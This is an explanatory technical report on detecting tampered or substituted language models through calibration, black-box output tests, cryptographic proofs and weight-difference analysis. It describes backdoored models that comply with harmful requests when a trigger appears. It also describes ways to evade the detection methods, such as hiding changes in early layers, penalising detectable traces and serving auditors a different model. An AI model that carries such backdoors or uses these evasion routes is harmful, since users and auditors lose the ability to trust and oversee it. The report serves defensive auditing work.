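| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat template added almost 0.03. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and the template raised it by 1.1.

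The effect can extend to subjects and languages missing from the training data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested models in 42 languages. Fine-tuning Gemma2-2B on one public instruction dataset raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which the training data did not include, models became more confident without becoming more accurate.

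Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy better while making its token probabilities match worse. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU. Accuracy was almost the same, at 71.8 and 71.7 per cent, but the ECE based on token probabilities rose from 0.044 to 0.213, while the ECE based on stated confidence fell from 0.408 to 0.298. The company should therefore never compare one model's stated confidence with the other's token probabilities.

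Most of these figures compare a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version. If the supplier started from an instruction-tuned model, that model was probably already overconfident, and further fine-tuning may not shift its calibration by the same amount.

### When fine-tuning improves calibration or lowers confidence

Fine-tuning can also make a model less certain. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them in six other languages. They used entropy to measure how widely each model spread its probability over the four options. Entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when all four are equally likely.

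The same training data and recipe can lower one model's confidence and raise another's. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy rose by an average of 0.42 bits, and by 1.05 bits in Amharic, while accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The average probability of the right answer barely changed. For GPT-OSS-120B, entropy fell by 0.34 bits and accuracy rose from 45.3 to 78.8 per cent. Haj Ahmed and colleagues attribute that improvement mainly to learning the format of the task.

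Calibration after fine-tuning also depends on the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B separately on three ordinary instruction datasets. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.113, 0.050 or 0.038, depending on the dataset, while its accuracy stayed between 63.8 and 65.4 per cent.

They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the training text. When they fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on one dataset, label smoothing reduced its ECE from 0.341 to 0.020 and changed its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A trainer can add a similar incentive to reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, but that adding a Brier score to the reward improved it.

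### What else can change the result

The number of bins can affect the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right at 81 per cent confidence and 80 of another 100 right at 89 per cent. With ten bins, all the answers fall between 80 and 90 per cent, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85 per cent, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.09.

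Real differences are usually smaller. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that changing from 10 to 20 bins altered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU by up to about 13 per cent of its value. The model mostly stated round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's boundary could move many answers into another bin. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama-3's calibration error in languages other than English stayed between 22.8 and 23.3 per cent with 10 to 25 bins. The company should fix the bins in advance and check whether its conclusion holds with a different number of bins.

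Small samples make the ECE both noisy and too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80 per cent confidence, the number it gets right will differ from 80 by about three on average, giving an ECE of about 0.03. With 10,000 answers, the average ECE would be about 0.003. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance errors never cancel between bins, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive value. More bins make this worse by leaving fewer answers in each. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) sets the number of bins to about the cube root of the sample size, or 14 bins for 3,000 questions.

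The prompt can affect calibration as much as fine-tuning does. Proskurina and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.005 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, compared with 0.066 in the table above, although both teams used ten bins. The difference presumably comes from how the teams prompted and scored the model, or which questions they used. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but underconfident when asked to write out their reasoning first.

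Models are also more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the same answers, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn.

Even an adjustment that never changes the most probable answer can change the ECE. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T before the software converts them into probabilities:

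P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two options have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, setting T to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The order stays the same, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't change. In one test by Wang and colleagues, this adjustment reduced a fine-tuned model's ECE from 0.205 to 0.154 while its accuracy stayed at 78.0 per cent. A hosting service could use a different temperature for ordinary reasons, and a customer might mistake the result for retraining. The company in our case runs both models itself, so it can set T to 1 for both.

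### Calibration drift as evidence

No published study appears to have used a shift in calibration to detect tampering, so nobody knows how often such a test would miss a tampered model or wrongly accuse a supplier. The closest work is *RESF*, which compares models' outputs on prompts chosen for their sensitivity to small changes in the weights. It reports detection accuracy of up to 98.8 per cent, but it does not measure calibration. It also treats temperature changes as harmless, whereas a test based on ECE could flag them.

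Comparing calibration may also add little to comparing token probabilities. In the worked example, average confidence rose from 75 to 86 per cent while the marks stayed the same. Those 11 points account for the whole rise in ECE, from 0.05 to 0.16. The company could have seen the rise in confidence in the token probabilities without knowing the right answers. Calibration adds only that the extra confidence was unjustified, which matters to anyone relying on the model but doesn't show who caused it or why.

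A usable test would need a measured false-alarm rate and a known sensitivity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how to measure both for another kind of change, in how often a model behaves as intended. The researchers put every question to each of 40 model versions twice, and on one set of questions the two results differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. They also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. This was about 3 points when a model's answers varied little, but over 20 in the least favourable comparison. They measured these changes against a control model fine-tuned without harmful data.

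The company can borrow this approach by measuring the ECE of several clean controls trained with different data samples, learning rates and random seeds. It can estimate the uncertainty from the choice of questions with a paired bootstrap, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. This means drawing a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, calculating the difference in ECE between the suspect and a control on that sample, and repeating this 1,000 times to see how much the difference varies. If the controls' ECEs ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, as they did for LLaMA3-8B after training on three innocent datasets, a suspect with an ECE of 0.10 would not stand out.

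A normal ECE doesn't rule out undisclosed fine-tuning either. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor that changes a model's confidence only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker could also correct a visible shift in calibration, since *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* shows that further fine-tuning can repair calibration.

Calibration is more useful for choosing what to investigate. If the suspect model is far more overconfident than every control on questions about one subject, the company can test its behaviour on that subject directly. This comparison needs enough questions per subject. MMLU has about 250, so even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of 0.02 or more by chance. With 57 subjects, a few will look unusual even if nobody has tampered with the model.

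## Testing a model that returns only text

Suppose the company rents the supplier's model through a website instead of downloading it. The company can send prompts and read the answers, but it can't hash the model's files or compare its probabilities.

A tester cannot identify a model from the name of the service alone. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by two routes. Eleven graders scored the answers as harmful on 57 per cent of the requests by one route and 12 per cent by the other. The gap remained when both routes reported the same version number. Different weights, hidden instructions or a filter might have caused it, and the answers alone cannot show which.

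### When two services are equal

A model usually picks its tokens at random, so two identical services can answer the same prompt differently. The examiner therefore compares distributions of responses. Two services are equal if

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every response y

where P is the reference's probability of giving the response and Q is the suspect's. A test starts from this hypothesis and rejects it if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance can explain.

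Testing can never confirm that a model is unchanged, because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A test with 25 prompts has about a 0.25 per cent chance of including the trigger, and repeating those prompts doesn't raise that chance.

Testing for equality with a public model is the right standard when a provider promises to serve that model unmodified. A provider might break that promise to save money, since a smaller or compressed model costs less to run. In our running case the supplier has disclosed an adaptation, so a comparison with the base model should show a difference. The company can instead save a set of answers on the day it approves the service and test later answers against them.

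### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two services' answers token by token. The examiner chooses about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each from both services, cutting every answer off at 50 tokens. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the examiner calculates the share of positions at which they have the same token:

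k(y, y′) = (number of positions where y and y′ match) / (number of positions)

A function like k, which measures the similarity of two items, is called a kernel. The distance between the services, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the suspect) − 2 × (average k between them)

Suppose two answers from the reference service match at 40 per cent of positions on average, two from the suspect service at 43 per cent, and one from each service at 40 per cent. The distance is 0.40 + 0.43 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.03. If the services were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

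To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the examiner draws two samples of answers from the reference model, calculates the distance between them and repeats this 1,000 times. If the examiner raises an alarm only when the tested model's distance from the reference exceeds 95 per cent of these distances, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. An examiner who cannot draw more answers from the reference model can shuffle the existing answers between the two groups, as in log probability tracking.

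Two long answers are almost never identical, so counting matches at each position works better with small samples than counting identical answers. However, it ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the test measures a distance of zero even though their answers never match.

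Gao and colleagues tried the test on five Llama and Mistral models, which they had compressed or altered to leave a statistical watermark in their text. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4 per cent, though it detected 16-bit rounding much less often. Changes are harder to detect when a service returns characters instead of tokens, as many do. When the test compared characters, it detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7 per cent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

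Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code, at a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time. The test prompts all came from Wikipedia, so the test could detect training on code using prompts about unrelated subjects, as log probability tracking can. A carefully trained backdoor may be much harder to detect.

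In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. To avoid penalising ordinary rounding, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers also looked less varied, which a lower temperature could explain without any change to the weights. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and reports that Together did not see the results before publication.

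### Testing one behaviour with a tolerance

The company in our case expects some differences from the base model, so it may prefer to test whether one behaviour has changed by more than an acceptable amount. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this. The method requires a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the chosen behaviour, such as toxicity.

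The examiner sends each new prompt to both models and marks the two answers. The test then treats the evidence as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the models differ. After each prompt, the money changes to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + φ(bₜ) − φ(b′ₜ)] / exp(ε)

Here bₜ is the reference's mark and b′ₜ is the suspect's. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier marks to give higher values to marks typical of the reference. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the examiner will accept between the two distributions of marks.

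If the true difference is within the tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so raising the alarm at 20 units keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent, however often the examiner checks the result. With an ordinary p-value, checking after every prompt and stopping at the first low value would produce far more false alarms.

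Suppose φ is 0.1 higher for the reference's mark than for the suspect's on every prompt. With no tolerance (ε = 0), the money grows by a factor of 1.1 per prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, it takes 67 prompts. With ε = 0.1, the factor falls just below 1, so the money shrinks and never reaches the 20 needed to raise the alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning, and saved ten versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80 per cent of trials. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent when they compared each original model with itself.

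They also fine-tuned Llama on five collections of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing computer code. All five versions became more toxic. The test flagged every version in every trial when its tolerance was set to the difference caused by a change in sampling settings. One version moved further from the original than a model deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests. A rise in toxicity is therefore poor evidence of intent. The company can set a fairer tolerance by measuring how far its clean controls move from the base model.

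The test cannot detect a behaviour that the examiner hasn't chosen to score. Richter and colleagues warn that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and that there is not yet a reliable way to score some serious behaviours, including deception.

### Watching for broken ties

A customer who wants to check a service every hour needs a much cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues developed one called B3IT, which uses border inputs. These are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer have almost exactly the same probability.

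The temperature setting makes these prompts useful. If the logit of one token is higher than its rival's by d, and no other token is in contention, the model picks it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose fine-tuning breaks a perfect tie by moving d from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025, which would take well over 100,000 answers to detect. At T = 0.001, it rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, and the service suddenly gives the same answer every time. On an ordinary prompt, where d might be 2, the same small change has no visible effect at low temperature, because the leading token still wins.

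Computer rounding makes exact ties between the most likely first tokens common enough to find, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. To find them, the examiner sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The examiner then chooses five of these prompts, called border inputs, and records 50 answers to each. Each later check needs only three new answers per input, or 15 requests.

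Three answers to a single border input would be unreliable. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all agree a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all of five independent inputs is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The test therefore averages the change in token frequencies over five inputs and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using TinyChange, their benchmark of small alterations to models. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and a year of hourly checks would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices. The best version of the kernel test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. On models fine-tuned for a single step, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87.

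They then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 78 per cent of them. On two other endpoints, the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token the model wrote.

B3IT is sensitive enough that it can also react to new hardware or software. It works best when it compares a service with its own past, because border inputs did not always carry over between providers' copies of the same model, although a border input on one copy was more likely than other prompts to be one on another. If the company found border inputs on its own computers, the ties might not appear on a supplier's service even if the supplier were honest. B3IT can therefore detect a change made after monitoring began, but not tampering that was already there.

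### Ranking answers and checking obscure facts

An examiner who can run the genuine model locally can use its probabilities even if the suspect returns only text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to the local model 100 times. The test scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens tend to be, then ranks the service's answer among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is as likely to rank 5th as 50th or 95th. If too many of the ranks cluster together, the service is probably running something other than the genuine model.

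The test detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. It also reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but it missed most 8-bit versions of models. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider who knows the method.

A harmless formatting change can also cause a false alarm. Hugging Face's service omitted the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model, which shifted every character by one position, and the kernel test detected a difference in every trial. With the space restored, the test detected a difference in only 21 per cent of trials.

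If only the developer can run a model, the examiner needs a trusted service as the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares how the trusted service and the service being tested answer questions about obscure numbers. Almost every model knows common facts, and a model's guesses about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. A model keeps giving the same answer to some questions between these extremes, and that answer is often a wrong one that other models don't share. These answers form a knowledge-boundary fingerprint.

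The examiner collects such questions from the trusted service, then asks the service the same questions again to measure how often its answers change. Suppose 6 of 300 answers change. The true rate could be somewhat higher than 2 per cent, so the test uses a cautious upper limit, here about 4.8 per cent. If the suspect then answers 27 of the 300 questions differently, the test raises an alarm, because the probability of at least 27 differences at a rate of 4.8 per cent is about 0.001.

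Across 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same or a lower price class, and it raised no false alarms. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 reseller endpoints and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as serving Anthropic's Claude models.

The fingerprint's main advantage is that it stays stable when a service changes how it presents the model. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials on five genuine models with various roles, temperatures and added documents. Their test raised no false alarms, while the kernel test raised 29. But this stability could also hide a small fine-tune. Their main experiments replaced one model with another, so they do not show whether the test would detect a backdoor that did not change the model's factual knowledge.

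### Choosing a test

| What the company wants to know | Suitable test | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers to its own prompts still follow the approved distribution | Kernel test | Saved answers and identical settings |
| Whether anything has changed since the last check | Border inputs | Earlier answers from the same service |
| Whether one behaviour has changed too much | Betting test with a tolerance | A way to mark the behaviour |
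| Whether a service runs a particular open-weight model | Rank-based test | A local copy of the model |
| Whether a reseller has replaced a closed model | Knowledge-boundary fingerprint | A trusted service with the genuine model |

For the adapted email model, the company could use border inputs as an inexpensive daily check and run the kernel test when that check detects a change. It would need the betting test to judge whether a particular behaviour had become unacceptable. The provenance tests described earlier instead look for similarities that survive fine-tuning.

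Sending more prompts helps only if the test measures something that the change to the model affected. *CertClaim* (2026) describes a test of token ranks on the coding model Devstral. Raising the number of prompts from 400 to 1,600 increased detection of a 6-bit version from 8.3 to 91.7 per cent and reduced false alarms from 6.0 to 1.2 per cent. But the test never detected more than 41.7 per cent of the merged versions, which combined the weights of different models and stayed close to the original.

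In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare how often two services choose each option when asked to pick a letter, number or colour. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. As with log probability tracking, an alarm does not identify its cause. They found that a reseller's changes to the settings could trigger one even when the model was genuine.

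### When auditors and customers get different models

All of these tests examine only the answers that the auditor receives. If a provider serves one model to auditors and another to users, even a perfect test provides no information about the model users get. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary-looking prompts and testing at unpredictable times, but they can't rule it out.

The 2026 study *Trust from afar* tested challenges on fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on a service that switched between models. Whether the challenges detected a change depended mainly on which ones were chosen and less on the kind of change. The switching service passed when every challenge consisted of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. The backdoored model passed every ordinary set of challenges but failed on the first prompt designed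 with knowledge of the trigger.

That last result is of limited use for finding an undisclosed backdoor, because the examiner doesn't know the trigger. GPT-2 is also much smaller than current models, which may need a different number of challenges. No statistical test can exclude switching, whatever the model's size, because the test has no evidence about answers the examiner didn't collect.

### Binding each answer to a model

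The same study proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the secret is the model's weights, which a supplier may not want to publish.

Before the service opens, the supplier publishes a commitment c, a short string computed from the weights θ in much the same way as a file's hash. The supplier cannot later find different weights that match it. For each prompt q, the service returns a response r and a proof that it knows weights θ for which

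commit(θ) = c and model(θ, q) = r

The company checks the proof against the published commitment. The supplier could not produce a valid proof if it used other weights for that answer. If every answer came with a proof, the company would no longer have to assume that its users got the same model as its auditors. If the model picks tokens at random, the proof also has to cover the random choices, or the supplier could choose among many possible answers.

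The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Later systems are faster, but *zkComposer* (2026) still describes proof times as substantial. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps such proofs as a fallback until they mature. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which software it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) recommends this as the most practical protection against substitution because it slows the service only modestly, though the customer must trust the hardware and its maker.

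A valid proof shows which weights produced an answer but, like a valid signature, it doesn't show whether those weights are safe. It also doesn't show that the supplier trained the model as described, which would take a separate proof of training. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes designs that link the final weights to a declared procedure and a committed dataset, though these would not show that the dataset was harmless.

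The proof also covers only the calculation it describes. If the supplier adds hidden instructions to the prompt before the model reads it, or edits the answer afterwards, the company will notice only if the proof refers to the exact text the company sent and received. Since the commitment keeps the weights secret, the company still has to judge the model by its answers. The proof lets the company apply what it learns in an audit to every later answer with the same commitment, but any trigger the audit missed will still be in the model.

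## Reading the difference between two sets of weights

The company in our running case has both models on its own computers, so it can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix W in the model, the weight difference is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If every entry in the difference is zero, that matrix has not changed. Otherwise the company has to interpret a table of small numbers, about 7 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both copies should be in the same number format, because quantising a model changes almost every weight slightly, and those rounding errors can hide the small changes from training.

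### Splitting the difference into directions

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. When a layer receives activations a, it computes Wa, so fine-tuning changes the result by ΔW × a. The change may be large for some activations and tiny for others. A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the activations for which it is largest, by splitting the weight difference into a sum of simple pieces:

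ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ. It changes the output by σ in the direction u when the activation has length 1 and points along v, and has no effect when the activation is at right angles to v. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

Suppose a weight difference has only four entries, measured in thousandths.

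| | Top row | Bottom row | Singular value | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 3, 1 | 2.75, 3 | | | |
| First piece | 2.4, 1.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second piece | 0.6, −0.8 | −0.45, 0.6 | 1.25 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The two pieces add up to the whole difference. For activations of (0.8, 0.6), the difference changes the output by (3, 4), which has length 5. Activations of (0.6, −0.8) are just as long, but for them the output changes by only (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25. To find out what the fine-tuning was for, an examiner would start with the texts that produce activations close to (0.8, 0.6).

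The company can also use the singular values to check part of the supplier's account. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 pieces, but a rank-16 LoRA can produce at most 16 with a singular value above zero. Apart from rounding errors, this remains true after the supplier merges the adapter into the full weights. If the supplier claims to have used only a rank-16 LoRA and the company finds hundreds of large singular values, somebody must also have changed the weights in another way.

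### Why size reveals little about purpose

The usual measure of a weight difference's total size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so in the example it is √(5² + 1.25²), or about 5.15. The norm cannot distinguish the example's matrix from one with two singular values of 3.64, which would change the output equally for activations in every direction.

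A harmful change can also be smaller than a legitimate one. *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft planted backdoors by editing as few as six neurons (single units within a layer).

A backdoor doesn't have to be concentrated in a few weights either. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated a backdoor's effect on the weights of image models by subtracting a clean fine-tune from a poisoned one trained for the same task. They measured sparsity from 0 to 1, where a higher value means fewer weights account for most of the change. On one dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.327 and two kinds of backdoor scored 0.330 and 0.333. The company couldn't repeat this subtraction exactly, because it doesn't have the supplier's training data, but it can use its clean controls as an approximation.

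### Monitoring the directions that changed most

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the largest components of the weight difference to monitor a fine-tuned model during use. Each layer of a language model has an attention block and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Each block ends in a matrix whose output is added to the model's internal state. Zhong and Raghunathan compare these two matrices with the base model's because they affect that state directly. From each difference, they take the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

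The examiner then runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations. For every token, the monitoring program calculates the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. Suppose one direction's similarity stays between −0.08 and 0.11 over many conversations. If a new conversation produces 0.31, the program raises an alarm and widens the range to include that value.

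False alarms become less likely as the number of ordinary conversations grows. If similar conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on any given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound reaches 1 per cent at 256,000 conversations. The real rate may be much lower, because one unusual conversation can fall outside several ranges at once.

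Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on nine backdoor set-ups, in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

| How the attacker trained the model | Set-ups | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 93% to 100% | about 0.6% |
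| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

They summarise these results as 93 to 100 per cent detection. That is true of eight set-ups, but detection was only 67 per cent for the LoRA model. They believe this was because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already included some of the trigger's effects. When they repeated the experiment with different trigger words, detection was much better.

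In the other eight set-ups, the method flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered prompts before the model wrote its first token, so a service could block the answer. But, like a benchmark, the method can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

Results varied more for models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. The method flagged 91 per cent of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 per cent of harmful requests in a model trained not to answer them. In a third model, which had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36 per cent. False alarms on ordinary conversations reached 1.8 per cent.

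The same directions can suggest what a fine-tune was for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran one million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had another language model describe what the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent.

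This approach can also miss subjects, so the company can't treat its descriptions as a complete list of what the supplier trained the model on. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the samples that Zhong and Raghunathan checked from OLMo's published training data, but none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

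### Reading a trigger without running the suspect

The November 2026 study *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which included the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor described earlier, describes how to look for an unknown trigger using the weights alone. The method is based on the assumption that training a model to react to a particular token must change how its early layers respond to that token. The examiner therefore measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

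A token reaches each layer as a list of activations. To obtain these lists, the examiner runs the trusted base model on every token, preceded by each of five neutral openings such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the examiner can reuse the lists for other suspects. The score of token k at a given layer is

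s(k) = average of |ΔW x(k)|

where x(k) is the token's list of activations and the average covers the matrices that receive the attention block's input, or those that receive the MLP's. In the small example above, a token with activations (0.8, 0.6) would score 5, and one with (0.6, −0.8) would score 1.25.

Choosing the token with the highest score doesn't work. When the researcher scored every token for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever their subject, so the same tokens score highly each time.

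The remedy is to compare each token's score with its own scores in clean models. The examiner makes at least five clean fine-tunes, plus one more to serve as the reference that the suspect's weights are subtracted from. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the difference between the two models in each pair gives every token another score. The standard score is then

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

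Suppose two tokens have the following scores.

| Token | Score in the suspect | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |

The word "the" has a higher raw score than "ledger", but it scores about as highly in clean models, while the score for "ledger" is six standard deviations above normal. The researcher tried both versions on three backdoors, and the standard scores identified the trigger every time while the raw scores never did. The clean models don't need to be fine-tuned for the same task as the suspect, so the company could make them without knowing what was in the supplier's data.

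The method checks five of the first nine layers and takes each token's highest standard score. It discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, then returns the single token with the highest score. It would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

The researcher fixed these rules before creating the triggers for the main test. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which resembled the trigger but came with honest answers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the real trigger. Eight of these backdoors were in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six were in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size.

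An examiner can also use the same scores to test whether a model has a backdoor, by flagging it if its highest score exceeds every score found in clean models set aside for this purpose. At first the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researcher rescaled every weight difference to the size typical of clean models, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. But six models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. Even if the true rate were 39 per cent, the test would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

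The evidence also comes only from models with half a billion parameters or fewer. The only task was answering questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training examples. A backdoor planted in a much larger model with a handful of examples might leave a fainter trace.

Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. They could leave the first 13 layers out of the poisoned training and add random changes of a normal size to those layers instead. The method then found none of eight triggers, although every backdoor still worked. Attackers could also add the method's score for the trigger to the training error, so that training penalised changes the method could detect. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at all four penalty strengths, while the attack still succeeded every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

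The penalty did not remove the trace completely. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places scanned, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have included the trigger, but the examiner would have had about ten candidates to check. The researcher didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause in clean models.

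### Detectors for poisoned adapters

If a supplier distributes a LoRA adapter as a separate file, the product BA is already the weight difference, so the examiner doesn't need to subtract anything. Several teams have used this to build programs that label an adapter as clean or poisoned without running it. Such a program could screen the thousands of adapters on a site like Hugging Face.

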